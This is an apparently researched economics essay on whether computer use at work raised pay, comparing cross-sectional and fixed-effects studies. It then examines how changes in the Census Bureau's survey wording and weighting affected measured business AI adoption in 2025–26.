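| Regression of pay growth, 1984–89 | Coefficient on growth in computer use | Standard error |
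|---|---|---|
| Krueger's own result | 0.105 | 0.029 |
| DiNardo and Pischke's replication | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| The same, plus average pay in 1984 | 0.113 | 0.034 |
| The same, plus average schooling in 1984 instead | −0.048 | 0.038 |

Controlling for starting pay made no difference, but starting pay is a poor control. An occupation whose 1984 pay looks high only because of sampling error will tend to show slow growth afterwards, which obscures any real link between skill and growth. Controlling for average schooling, which avoids this problem, turned the computer coefficient negative. Each extra year of average schooling in 1984 was associated with 0.016 log points more pay growth over the next five years, so pay in an occupation that typically employed college graduates grew 0.064 log points more than in one that typically employed high school graduates.

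Autor and colleagues, including Krueger himself, were working on the same question and suggested using schooling.

Adding schooling to the regression barely raised the standard error, so the data could still separate the influence of computers from that of education. An effect of 0.105 lies about four standard errors above the new estimate. Even with schooling included, the regression explains only 11 percent of the variation in pay growth. DiNardo and Pischke concluded that Krueger's occupation results were not robust, and that pay growth followed an occupation's skill level more closely than its computer use.

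The pencil result is a strong objection to the claim that workers earned more because they used computers. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that computers raised demand for educated workers. If they did, wages in occupations with many graduates rose partly because of computers, and controlling for schooling removes that increase along with the bias.

### How much the pencil comparison settles

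DiNardo and Pischke concluded that the computer coefficient may mostly reflect unobserved heterogeneity, but they allowed that some workers may have earned a real return from using computers. In the published abstract, they wrote only that the findings "cast some doubt on the literal interpretation" of the premium. Spitz-Oener called the evidence "merely suggestive" but noted that economists generally took it as confirmation that the premium was spurious, and that research on the premium nearly stopped.

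American data gave the placebo test less support than German data did. Young workers in High School and Beyond who used a calculator on the job earned 0.021 to 0.024 log points more, with a standard error of 0.012, while computer users earned about 0.11 more. In Germany in 1985/86, the calculator premium was 0.128. If the computer premium only reflected office work, the American calculator premium should have been larger. However, the American sample had no college graduates, and in the jobs open to other workers, calculator use may not have distinguished good positions from bad ones.

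Handel found better American evidence in the January 1991 Current Population Survey, which asked how often people did eight tasks at work. All eight were associated with higher pay. People who read letters every day earned 0.262 log points more than those who never did, and daily computer users earned 0.234 more than those who never used one. Reading and writing take some skill, so these tasks are a less clean placebo than using a pencil, but reading letters is unlikely to raise pay by more than three years of schooling would.

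When Handel put all eight tasks into one regression, the premium for daily computer use fell from 0.234 to 0.146. Adding controls for detailed occupation, industry and time with the employer reduced it to 0.084, which was still larger than the premiums for most of the other tasks. But about a fifth of respondents said their computer skills were not good enough for their job, and they earned no less than similar people who were satisfied with theirs, which suggests that better computer skills may not raise pay. Neither result is firm, because so many answers are missing from that survey.

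The German data behave much like Handel's. DiNardo and Pischke also entered all the tools together, which lets each coefficient pick up only what the others do not. These are the results with detailed occupations in the equation as well:

| Log points | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Telephone | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| Calculator | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
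| Pen or pencil | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.007 |

When both tools were in the same regression, pencil use had a larger coefficient than computer use in 1979. By 1991/92 the pencil coefficient was smaller than its standard error of 0.008, while the computer coefficient was almost ten times its standard error. The famous comparison between pencils and computers therefore depends partly on entering the tools one at a time.

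The remaining computer coefficient need not be a real effect, though. DiNardo and Pischke argued that each tool is an imperfect marker of ability or type of job, and that some tools are better markers than others. Suppose that 30 percent of workers hold senior jobs that pay 0.20 log points more, and that no tool affects pay. Among senior workers, 90 percent use a computer and 90 percent use a pencil. Among the rest, 12 percent use a computer and 55 percent use a pencil. Within each group, using one is unrelated to using the other. Overall use then matches the German shares for 1991/92, and a regression with both tools gives a premium of 0.136 for the computer and 0.031 for the pencil. DiNardo and Pischke's actual figures for that year, with all tools but without occupations, were 0.126 and 0.036. The similarity does not prove that this is what happened, but computers can have a larger coefficient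 than pencils merely because computer use is a better marker of a senior job.

The results for telephones support the same suspicion. In the most demanding regression for 1991/92, workers who used a telephone still earned 0.048 log points more, although practically everyone knows how to use one. Whatever produced that difference could also have produced much of the 0.069 log point difference for computers.

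These findings don't settle whether computers changed the wage structure. Lang, whose 2002 reply Spitz-Oener cites, objected that computers could have changed it without any premium for the people who used them. If a firm's computers make its engineers more useful, the firm will want more engineers and bid up their pay, whether or not those engineers use a computer themselves. Autor and colleagues took a similar view in the 1998 journal version of *Computing Inequality*. They described the meaning of the premium as "currently the subject of debate" and compared industries instead, finding that the shift towards college graduates had been largest where computer use grew fastest. They acknowledged that hiring graduates might have led industries to adopt computers.

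A survey that covers each worker only once cannot answer the narrower question of whether a particular worker's pay rises when they get a computer. DiNardo and Pischke pointed to the first studies that had followed the same people over time, in France and Britain, but the results of those studies conflicted.

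## Following the same workers: what later studies made of the premium

The French and British studies applied fixed effects to individual workers. An example with two workers shows how the method works.

Suppose that neither Anna nor Ben uses a computer at work in 1991. Anna gets one in 1992, and Ben never does.

| | Hourly pay, 1991 | Hourly pay, 1993 | Change in log pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $20.00 | $21.40 | 0.068 |
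| Ben | $16.00 | $16.80 | 0.049 |
| Gap in log pay | 0.223 | 0.242 | 0.019 |

An economist with only the 1993 figures would see Anna, who uses a computer, earning 0.242 log points, or 27 percent, more than a non-user. But she already earned 0.223 log points more than the same non-user in 1991, when neither had a computer. The fixed-effects estimate of the premium is the increase in the gap between 1991 and 1993, which is 0.019 log points, or about 2 percent.

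As a log wage regression, the calculation starts from

ln(wage) = m + t + c · use + e

where m is the worker's own pay level, which covers talent, family background and anything else that lasts, and t is the general level of pay in that year. Subtracting the 1991 equation from the 1993 one cancels m:

change in ln(wage) = change in t + c · change in use + change in e

Ben's use did not change, so his raise of 0.049 measures the change in t. Anna's use went from 0 to 1, so her raise of 0.068 is the change in t plus c, and c is 0.019. With thousands of workers, least squares makes this comparison for all of them at once. Only people who start or stop using a computer provide information about c. Someone who used one at both dates only helps measure the general rise in pay, as Ben does.

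### Almost no raise in France

France's statistical office interviewed workers about their jobs and pay in 1991, 1992 and 1993, and in 1993 it also asked whether they used a computer and since when. In *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999) found that computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, much as in the United States, but that the users were already better paid before they had a computer. The estimated total return to computer use was 2 percent.

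In *Utilisation de l'informatique, salaire et risque de chômage*, a report for the French planning commission, Gollac and Kramarz showed how far controls alone could reduce the premium. These are their estimates for monthly pay in 1993, and each row adds controls to those in the row above.

| Controls | Computer premium |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Sex, age, nationality, diploma, marital status, hours and region | 17% |
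| Use of other new tools, such as fax machines and robots | 10% |
| Type, size and location of employer, and years with the firm | 6% |
| Supervising other people | 4% |
| 46 details of how the worker's job and hours were organised | 3% |

The other tools in the third row included the Minitel, a simple terminal that gave French telephone users access to online services. Minitel users earned 5 percent more, half the computer premium in the same regression, although the terminal took little skill to use. The controls in the last rows of the table may remove too much of the premium, because a computer can itself change how someone's work is organised.

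Among the workers they could follow over all three years, Gollac and Kramarz found that computer users earned 7 percent more per hour than non-users. When they tracked each worker's pay over time, those who started using a computer got practically no raise when they did so. DiNardo and Pischke, who had seen a 1995 draft of the French research, put the estimate at less than 1 percent. In some versions of the calculation, pay rose with computer experience, by 0.7 percent in the first year and by at most about 2.5 percent after four or five years.

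The weak point is that researchers inferred who used a computer in 1991 and 1992 from what people remembered in 1993. The question was also ambiguous. The wording was, in effect, "Since when have you, personally, been working on this machine?", and a worker could take "this machine" to mean computers in general or the one on the desk. Someone who had used computers since 1985 and got a new one in 1992 could therefore be counted as a beginner, despite having no reason to get a raise. If half the apparent beginners were people like this, the estimate would be about half the true effect.

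Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz considered misdated answers in a 1997 version of their article, *New Technologies, Wages and Worker Selection*, and concluded that the total return could not exceed 4 percent. Such errors could therefore hide a small premium, but not one of 15 percent.

A two-year window may also be too short to capture the return. French pay scales often kept employers from rewarding a new skill immediately, and only 6 percent of computer users said that using one had raised their grade, rising to 10 percent among those who spent at least three hours a day at a screen. These answers make a slow return plausible, but they also make it hard to believe that the large pay gap between users and non-users was a reward for using the computer.

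### Most of the gap survives in Britain

*Skill-Biased Technical Change and Wages* (Bell 1996) used a study of people in Great Britain born between 3 and 9 March 1958, which recorded their pay at age 23, in 1981, and at 33, in 1991. In 1991, computer users earned 0.194 log points, or 21 percent, more than non-users with similar schooling, employers and industries. Bell then compared growth in pay since 1981, which was 0.149 log points higher for the computer users, so about three quarters of the premium remained. DiNardo and Pischke, citing an earlier draft, put the remaining share at about two thirds.

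Bell also looked at 990 people who worked for the same firm at both dates, which removes lasting differences between firms as well as between people. For them the 1991 premium was 0.077 and the fixed-effects estimate was 0.047, so Bell concluded that unobserved heterogeneity could explain at most 40 percent of the premium. But with nearly the same controls, the premium in the whole sample was 0.147, almost twice as large. Some of the difference probably came from people who had moved to firms that both paid well and had computers, which the whole-sample estimate does not remove.

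Bell had better evidence on ability than Krueger. The study included reading and mathematics scores from age 16. Higher scores went with higher pay, but controlling for them reduced the premium only from 0.183 to 0.156. Bell also ran a kind of placebo test by relating computer use in 1991 to pay in 1981. If computer users were simply more able, they should also have earned more in 1981. They did, but only by about 0.02 to 0.03 log points after controls. The return to test scores had risen by about half over the decade, so Bell scaled the 1981 gap of 0.024 up to 0.036, which was still far below the 1991 premium of 0.112.

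The British data also contradicted the German finding about computer knowledge. Bell included both computer use at work and the ability to use a computer in one regression, and only use was associated with higher pay (a coefficient of 0.204, against −0.016 for ability).

However, the 1981 survey had no question about computers. Bell assumed that nobody in the sample used one then, or that employers did not pay for it. This is not exactly true, because 15 percent of the sample said in 1991 that their computer skills were no better than ten years earlier. Bell counted these people as having the skills in 1981 and found that they earned no more than others then, which makes the assumption easier to accept. The premium was also 0.134 log points for men who left school at the minimum age and started their first jobs in 1974, when none of them could have been using a computer.

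The workers' age is a harder problem. A future manager and a future clerk may earn much the same at 23, before employers have learned who is good, and very different amounts at 33. If so, the small pay gap in 1981 is weak evidence that the two groups were equally able, and pay growth over the next ten years includes returns to ability as well as any returns to computer use. Bell allowed pay to grow at different rates for people with different schooling and test scores, which accounts for the part of ability that those measures capture. Gollac and Kramarz raised a similar objection, and added that people change between 23 and 33 and that firms had come to want different qualities in workers.

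### What fixed effects do not remove

As in Krueger's comparison of occupations, a rising price for talent can look like an effect of computers. In the example, Anna's lead over Ben in 1991 was 0.223. If the pay for whatever makes Anna better rose by 10 percent over the next two years, her lead would grow to 0.245 even if computers had no effect on pay, and the method would produce a computer premium of 0.022. Spitz-Oener repeats DiNardo and Pischke's suggestion that this could explain why the estimates for the two countries differ. Pay differences widened in Britain from the early 1980s but not in France, so Bell's estimate is more likely than the French one to include a rising price for talent.

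Timing causes a similar error. Suppose Anna got the computer because of a promotion, and the promotion alone was worth 0.019 log points. The fixed-effects estimate would be the same, even though the computer had no effect on her pay. Bell controlled for promotions, but a career can speed up without a formal promotion, and an employer who sees a worker improving may give them a computer and a raise at the same time. Controlling for promotion can also remove part of a real effect, if workers were promoted because of their computer skills.

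Other errors make the estimate too small. Employers seldom cut pay, as Spitz-Oener points out, so a worker who stops using a computer usually keeps any premium. In a fixed-effects estimate, that worker counts as evidence that the computer made no difference.

Mistakes about who uses a computer distort the estimates even more. Suppose computers raise pay by 0.10 log points and users are otherwise like non-users. Out of 1,000 workers, 300 use a computer at both of two dates, 600 use one at neither date, and 100 start in between. In each survey, a random 5 percent of workers answer incorrectly. Comparing users with non-users at the second date gives a premium of 0.089, close to the true 0.10.

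The comparison over time gives 0.048. Of the 900 workers whose use did not change, about 86 appear to have started or stopped because one of their two answers was wrong. Only 100 workers really changed, so nearly half of the apparent changes are false, and the workers wrongly counted as changing got no unusual raise. The same 5 percent error rate lowers the estimate by 11 percent in the other method and by more than half in the comparison over time. Payroll records, which researchers in Denmark have since used to follow AI users, can correct errors in pay but not errors in who used the tool.

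Fixed-effects estimates can therefore be too low or too high. The estimate for France, where the start dates were unreliable and the pay structure was stable, is more likely to be too low, while the estimate for Britain is more likely to be too high.

### The pencil premium disappears

Spitz-Oener analysed a newer wave, from 1998/99, of the German survey that had produced the pencil result. She had no repeated interviews with the same workers, so she could still only compare different people at one date. But the survey now covered the employer's size, industry and performance, and included detailed information on what people did at work.

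| 1998/99, log points | Computer | Pencil |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling for personal characteristics | 0.182 | 0.033 |
| The same, plus tasks at work | 0.123 | 0.016 |
| The same, plus employer and federal state | 0.122 | 0.016 |
| The same, plus 77 occupations | 0.076 | 0.005 |

The journal version of Spitz-Oener's article came out in 2008, eleven years after DiNardo and Pischke's. Once she controlled for tasks, the pencil premium was too small to distinguish from zero, while computer users still earned about 8 percent more with every control included.

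Her explanation, which she calls speculative, is that computers replace routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer can reduce to rules, and help with analytical tasks and interactive ones, which involve dealing with other people. She sorted the activities in the survey into five categories and compared how occupations changed between 1979 and 1998/99. In occupations where computer use grew faster, work shifted faster towards analytical and interactive tasks and away from routine ones. In those where pencil use grew faster, work shifted away from interactive tasks and towards routine mental ones. Analytical and interactive tasks were associated with higher pay.

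In 1979, computer users and pencil users both worked in office, technical and sales jobs. By 1998/99, computer users still held these jobs, but pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians, masons or nurses.

This account explains why the pencil premium vanished, but it weakens the conclusion that the computer premium must now be real. In the 1998/99 sample, 92 percent of workers used a pencil, up from 65.6 percent in DiNardo and Pischke's figures for 1991/92. With pencils so common, using one no longer distinguished office workers from others, so the missing pencil premium cannot show how much of the computer premium comes from having an office job.

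When Spitz-Oener put all the tools into one regression on the same data, people who worked sitting down still earned significantly more, and so did people who used calculators. The computer premium in that regression was about 15 percent. Sitting down does not by itself raise productivity, so some of the bias that DiNardo and Pischke found was still there.

Spitz-Oener also estimated that computers raised the pay of those who used them by 0.138 log points, but would raise the pay of an average worker by 0.120. Employers had apparently given computers to the people who would gain most from them. Even an unbiased estimate of what users gain would then overstate what the remaining non-users could expect if a tool were extended to them.

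### Skills, industries and timing

Handel's objection that learning to use a computer can hardly raise wages as much as two years of schooling applies to the large estimates. Handel's lowest estimate for the United States, 0.066 log points in 1991, is less than the return to a year of schooling. The French estimate of 2 percent equals the return to a few months of schooling, which is a believable gain from learning office software.

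But Handel also found that workers who had received computer training in their current job earned no more than others, while those trained in management or in the technical skills of their occupation did earn more. This counts against the idea that employers were paying for a scarce computer skill. Handel acknowledged that the computer training may have gone to workers who lagged behind their colleagues, which would hide a real gain in pay.

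Autor and colleagues explained their industry results by arguing that computers had changed how firms organised work, and therefore the demand for different kinds of workers. Across 191 industries, the share of college graduates rose by an average of 0.36 percentage points a year between 1979 and 1993. Their regression implied that the share would have risen by only 0.03 points a year in an industry where computer use did not grow.

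If computers caused this, they account for nearly all the growth in graduate employment over those years, though Autor and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation. The comparison also includes the effect of one worker's computer on another worker's pay, which worker fixed effects miss. Suppose Anna's computer makes Ben more useful to the firm, and Ben gets a raise. In the two-worker example, the fixed-effects method treats Ben's raise as part of the general rise in pay and subtracts it from Anna's. A small fixed-effects premium is therefore compatible with a large effect of computers on the wage structure.

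The timing of the rise in inequality is the best argument against such a large effect. Handel calculated that the variance of log wages, a standard measure of inequality, grew by about a quarter between 1979 and 1993, and that nearly half of the increase came between 1981 and 1983, during a deep recession. Computer use, by contrast, spread steadily from 1984 to 1993. Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, added that inequality stabilised in the 1990s although computers kept improving.

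In Autor and colleagues' figures, the change came earlier still. Under strong simplifying assumptions, demand for graduates within industries grew by 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, 3.0 percent in the 1970s and 2.8 percent in the 1980s. This fits a slow transformation that began with mainframes, but it shows no special role for the personal computer in the 1980s.

### The dispute after 2008

By 2008, few newer estimates supported a premium of 10 to 15 percent for computer use itself. Zoghi and Pabilonia (2006), in *Which Workers Gain Upon Adopting a Computer?*, followed Canadian workers and controlled for lasting differences between people and between workplaces. Within a year of adopting a computer, the average worker earned 3.6 percent more than a worker who had never used one. The gain was larger for managers, professionals and highly educated workers. In French cross-sectional data,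 the premium went almost entirely to workers with little schooling, and it disappeared when Gollac and Kramarz followed those workers over time.

Economists who believe in a real premium can point out that the Canadian estimate is positive even though the method understates it when workers misreport computer use. They can add that one year is a short time for an employer to notice a new skill and pay for it. Bell's ten-year comparison gave a larger figure, and in the French estimates that showed a gain, the gain grew with experience.

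Sceptics can reply that the estimated premium falls almost every time researchers know more about the worker or the job. In France it fell from 46 percent to 3 percent without fixed effects, and in Britain the 1991 premium fell by about half for people who had stayed with one employer. Fixed effects also can't rule out that the remaining 3 or 4 percent is a raise the worker was about to get anyway.

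The sceptics have the better case against Krueger's original range. These studies did not settle whether the true premium is zero or a few percent, because none of them assigned computers to workers at random, and the answer depends on how often people misreported when they began to use one.

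## The US Census Bureau's change of question about business AI use

Economists who debated the computer wage premium roughly agreed on how many people used computers, but the number of people using AI was in dispute. By 2025, surveys of American workers found that 35 to 40 percent used AI on the job, while the main survey of American firms found that only 5 to 7 percent of businesses did. Workers might have been using AI without their employers' knowledge, or firms might have been reluctant to admit to using it. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that most of the gap came from measurement. Its clearest evidence is a change the Census Bureau made to one survey question in November 2025.

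### The old question and the new one

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is a Census Bureau survey of American firms. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million employers outside farming into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each business every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms answered each round.

The Bureau added AI to the survey in September 2023. It asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the first result as 3.7 percent, and Goldschlag puts the rate at 10 percent by September 2025. The first result looked low because McElheran, Li and colleagues had found in *AI Adoption in America* that a little under 6 percent of firms used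 at least one of five named AI technologies in 2018. Together, the two figures suggest that business use of AI did not grow over the five years in which ChatGPT was released.

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau changed "producing goods or services" in its AI question to "any of its business functions". The first reading under the new wording was 17.3 percent, up from 10 percent under the old. Some of that increase was real growth in use. Allen found that the old measure had risen by 3.9 points in its last year, or about a third of a point a month. Two more months at that rate would have taken it to about 10.7 percent. The other 6.6 points came from the change in wording.

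Accounts differ on what the Bureau originally wanted to measure. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), three of its statisticians contrast use in production with simple tasks such as drafting emails, which the old wording left out. Allen also describes a cautious question meant to capture significant use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, the longer study behind the St. Louis Fed article, interpret the Bureau's announcement of the change to mean that it had hoped to capture more than production, but that tests and expert advice suggested the wording was too narrow.

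A firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have answered no in September and yes in November, even though its use of AI had not changed. The two questions measure different things, so the Bureau's figures form two separate series. A chart that joined them would show business use of AI growing by more than 70 percent in two months. Nobody can convert the old figures exactly, because no survey round included both questions.

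A single correction factor would not work, because the jump varied by industry. Among the five large industries that Allen compared, the relative increase was smallest in professional services, at 47 percent, and largest in manufacturing, at 159 percent. In percentage points, professional services rose more, by 10.6 points (from about 23 to 33 percent), compared with 7.5 points in manufacturing (from about 5 to 12 percent). A consultancy that drafts its reports with AI uses it to produce its service and could say yes to either question. A manufacturer may use AI in the sales office but not in production, and the old question missed more than half of the manufacturers that used AI.

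The change also altered which firms appeared to use AI most. Under the old wording, firms with one to four employees had above-average rates. Bick and colleagues calculated that excluding firms with fewer than ten employees would have lowered the early 2025 rate from 7.0 to 6.3 percent. In November 2025, excluding them raised the rate from 17.3 to 19.4 percent. Large companies have marketing, personnel and IT departments where someone may use AI, and the new question, unlike the old one, counted that use.

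### A European survey that lists eight technologies

To estimate how much the old question had missed, Bick and colleagues turned to Europe. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, coordinates a yearly survey of technology in firms with at least ten employees. In early 2025, national statistical agencies surveyed 157,000 of them. The person who answers sees a list of AI technologies and ticks those that the firm uses:

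- analysis of written language
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or program code
- recognition of objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- software that automates workflows or helps with decisions
- machines that move by themselves, such as robots and drones
- generation of pictures, video or sound

A firm that ticks at least one AI technology counts as a user and then indicates which of seven business functions it uses AI for. In 2025, 20 percent of firms in the EU used AI, but only 4 percent used it in production. Among the users, 35 percent used AI in marketing or sales, 31 percent in organising business processes, 23 percent in accounting and 21 percent in production.

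Across the European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production. The two rates had a correlation of 0.86, so one can be used to predict the other. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms said they used AI in production, a rate that only Sweden and Austria exceeded. From the European pattern, Bick and colleagues projected that 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. When the Bureau asked its broader question that November, it found that half that share did.

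### Between 17 and 34 percent

Bick and colleagues think the new American question still misses many users. They judged firm size unimportant as an explanation, although the European survey leaves out the smallest firms. Firm size seems to matter more than they concluded. In their own figures, restricting both rates to firms with at least ten employees lowers the projected rate from 34.0 to 30.0 percent and raises the measured rate from 17.3 to 19.4 percent. The gap between the projected and measured rates shrinks from 16.7 points to 10.6, or by more than a third.

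The list of technologies is a likelier reason for the rest. Someone who sees "speech recognition" on a form may remember the software that transcribes the firm's calls, which the words "artificial intelligence" alone would not bring to mind. Some evidence comes from the Bureau's AI supplement to the BTOS, which ran between December 2023 and February 2024. In it, 8.8 percent of firms ticked at least one of 18 technologies, while 5.0 percent said yes to the regular question. If a list raised the answers to today's broader question by the same proportion, 17.3 percent would become 30 percent. However, the supplement covered the previous six months and the regular question only two weeks, so the longer period accounts for some of the difference.

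Newer evidence suggests a smaller effect. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Bureau ran another supplement, which named 15 business functions, from customer service to legal compliance. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 percent of those the Bureau contacted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put overall use in those months at 18 percent, in line with the regular question. The supplement also covered what workers did with AI, and by that measure 23 percent of firms used it. More detailed questions therefore found more users, but 23 percent is still well below the projection.

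The projection may also be too high. It assumes that "production" means the same thing in both surveys, but the European form gives defect detection, predictive maintenance, drones and assembly robots as examples. A European law firm that drafts contracts with AI could easily decide that none of these applies and tick "administration". An American law firm asked about "producing goods or services" had good reason to say yes. If so, the American 7 percent includes firms that the European survey would have counted under another category. Because the projection multiplies that figure by a ratio near five, each extra percentage point adds nearly five points to the result.

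The projection also becomes less plausible when it starts from later data. By October 2025, 10 percent of American firms used AI in production, and the same method puts use for any purpose at 45.4 percent. That estimate extrapolates beyond the evidence, because even Sweden, the highest European country, had reached only 9 percent when the agencies collected their data.

The European data are good evidence that the old American question missed a large part of business AI use, and the jump in November 2025 confirmed it. The European data provide little basis for an exact American rate, but for firms with at least ten employees, a reasonable guess for 2025 is between the measured 19 percent and the projected 30 percent.

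### Counting firms and counting employees

Even with better wording, a firm-weighted rate would not match a survey of workers. The size classes in Allen's note for the Federal Reserve show how much the adoption rate can change when the same answers are weighted by workers instead of firms. The adoption rates in the fourth column are invented for illustration.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Illustrative adoption rate | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
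|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 15% | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 35% | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 60% | 0.5 | 33.7 |
| All firms | | | | 16.0 | 43.0 |

Each class's contribution is its adoption rate multiplied by its share of firms or of employment. In this example, 16 percent of firms use AI and 43 percent of employees work for a firm that does. If the rate among the largest firms fell from 60 to 30 percent, the firm-weighted rate would fall from 16.0 to 15.7 percent, while the employment-weighted rate would fall from 43 to 26 percent.

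The 78 percent in Allen's comparison comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly survey of business executives. In November 2025, 1,032 executives reported which of seven kinds of AI their firms used, including robotics, text generation and "other". The 78 percent is the share of firms that used at least one kind. The share for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was 54 percent.

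Allen suggests that the 60-point gap between the 78 percent and the 18 percent in the BTOS comes largely from the different mix of firms and the weighting. But weighting alone cannot account for the whole gap. Even if every firm with at least 250 employees used AI, and the illustrative rates held for the rest, the employment-weighted rate would be 65 percent, 13 points below the 78 percent.

The remaining gap is wider in the Bureau's own data. Bonney and colleagues weighted the answers from the 2025–26 supplement by employment and got 32 percent, while the Atlanta survey found 78 percent for almost the same months. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap between the surveys. The illustrative rate of 60 percent for the largest firms was too high for the BTOS, in which the Bureau found 37 percent in spring 2026.

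The Atlanta survey also has an unweighted rate, 69.4 percent, but it isn't comparable to the BTOS figure because firms with at least 250 employees made up 27.4 percent of the survey's respondents and only 0.9 percent of American firms. At the illustrative rates in the table, an unweighted sample with that mix would show 33 percent of firms using AI, twice the true 16 percent.

The other 46 points must come from the questions, from the people who answered them, or from which firms chose to take part.

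### Who answers for the firm

Yotzov and colleagues, whose survey of executives in four countries includes the Atlanta data, argue that senior executives are best placed to know whether a firm uses AI. The Bureau does not specify who should fill in the BTOS form. The form also covers revenue, staffing and business prospects, so the respondent probably has a broad view of the business but may not know which software the marketing team uses.

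Bick and colleagues tested this explanation using data from Germany, where both kinds of survey exist. Eurostat asks that the respondent be a decision-maker responsible for information technology or, in a small firm, the managing director or owner. These people should know at least as much about the firm's software as its other executives do, yet they reported far less AI use.

| Germany | European firm survey, early 2025 | Executive survey, January 2026 |
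|---|---|---|
| Any AI technology | 26% | 65% |
| Generating text | 9% | 46% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 6% | 21% |
| Image recognition or processing | 7% | 15% |
| Generating pictures, video or sound | 14% | 30% |
| Robots and autonomous vehicles | 2% | 4% and 3% |

The two surveys took place almost a year apart, and the executive figures are employment-weighted, so some difference was to be expected. The difference is smallest for robots and vehicles, which respondents can hardly overlook and few would claim without having. It is largest for text generation, where one person's occasional use of a chatbot might or might not count as the firm's. Bick and colleagues point out that the executives first answered a question about how often they personally used AI, which may have led some to count their own use as their firm's. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use.

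The BTOS form lets respondents answer that they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and 10 to 11 percent did so in the last four rounds of 2025. If all of them worked at firms that used AI, the AI use rate would have been 28 or 29 percent instead of 18. The "don't know" answers could therefore explain much, but not all, of the gap with the European projection, and very little of the gap with the Atlanta survey.

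Ignorance is harder to measure when respondents do not notice it. The owner of a five-person firm knows what everyone does, but an administrator at a company with 5,000 employees may honestly answer no while three departments use AI. Such errors would hardly affect the firm-weighted rate but could greatly lower the employment-weighted rate, because the largest firms account for more than half of its weight.

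The reported rate of AI use is also uncertain because about nine in ten of the businesses that the Bureau contacted for the 2025–26 supplement did not answer. If firms that use AI are more willing to fill in a form about it, or less willing because they are busier, the rate is wrong by an amount that can't be calculated from the answers alone.

### Readings since the change

The series based on the new question has risen steadily. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows it going from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. That increase of 7.3 points in 46 weeks equals the difference between the last figure from the old question and the first from the new one.

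Firms' forecasts suggest that they understand the new question consistently. According to Goldschlag, firms expected in November 2025 that AI use would rise by about four percentage points in six months, which would have meant roughly 21 percent by mid-May. The mid-May reading was 20.6 percent. A series can have the wrong level and still track growth, provided the errors stay about the same.

AI use grew among smaller firms as well as large ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six survey rounds up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249, 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99, and between 21 and 24 percent in every smaller class. Weighting these rates by the shares in the table above, with 23 percent for all firms under 50 employees, gives about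 23 percent of firms using AI and about 34 percent of employees working at such firms. The second figure is probably a little low, because it treats a firm with 250 employees and one with 100,000 as equally likely to use AI.

The question changed again after the White House issued an executive order on 29 September 2026, telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The legal definition stayed the same (Inside the Suits 2026, *The government stops saying AI*). Since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", noting that this was formerly AI. The question also has new examples, including generative tools for marketing, product design and coding, as well as forecasting and pricing software.

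The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. A drop of 0.4 points is normal for this series, which fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February without any change of wording. The Bureau returns to each panel after 12 weeks, so comparing each reading with the same panel's previous one is a better test. In the six rounds before the renaming, the rate was 1.8 to 3.2 points higher than the panel's previous reading. In the two rounds after it, the increases were 2.4 and 2.6 points.

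The new name had no visible effect on the share of firms that said yes, but the unfamiliar term could have put some people off while the more familiar examples prompted others, so that the two effects offset each other. The share of firms that do not know whether they use the technology has risen to 13.9 percent, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has shown that the new name is the cause.

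### Where firms and workers still disagree

The St. Louis Fed economists concluded that the disconnect between firm and worker surveys was "mostly illusory". That is largely right for the original gap, when surveys found that 5 to 7 percent of firms and 35 to 40 percent of workers used AI. The old question left out most business functions, and the firm figure counted every firm equally, whatever its size. In Europe, where the firm question was broad from the start, the share of workers who use AI is on average only 4 percentage points higher than the share of firms.

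If firms and workers answer accurately, the employment-weighted share of firms using AI should be higher than the share of workers using it. In the United States, the firm rate was lower in the winter of 2025–26, when 32 percent of employees worked for a firm that said it used AI in its business functions and about 41 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI for their jobs.

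The supplement's questions about workers' tasks reduce the conflict but do not remove it. Weighted by employment, 41 percent of firms said their workers used AI for tasks such as writing or searching for information. For both the firms and the workers to be right, nearly every employee of those firms would have to use AI. The worker survey also covers government employees, whom the business survey leaves out, but there are too few of them to explain a gap this large unless nearly all of them use AI.

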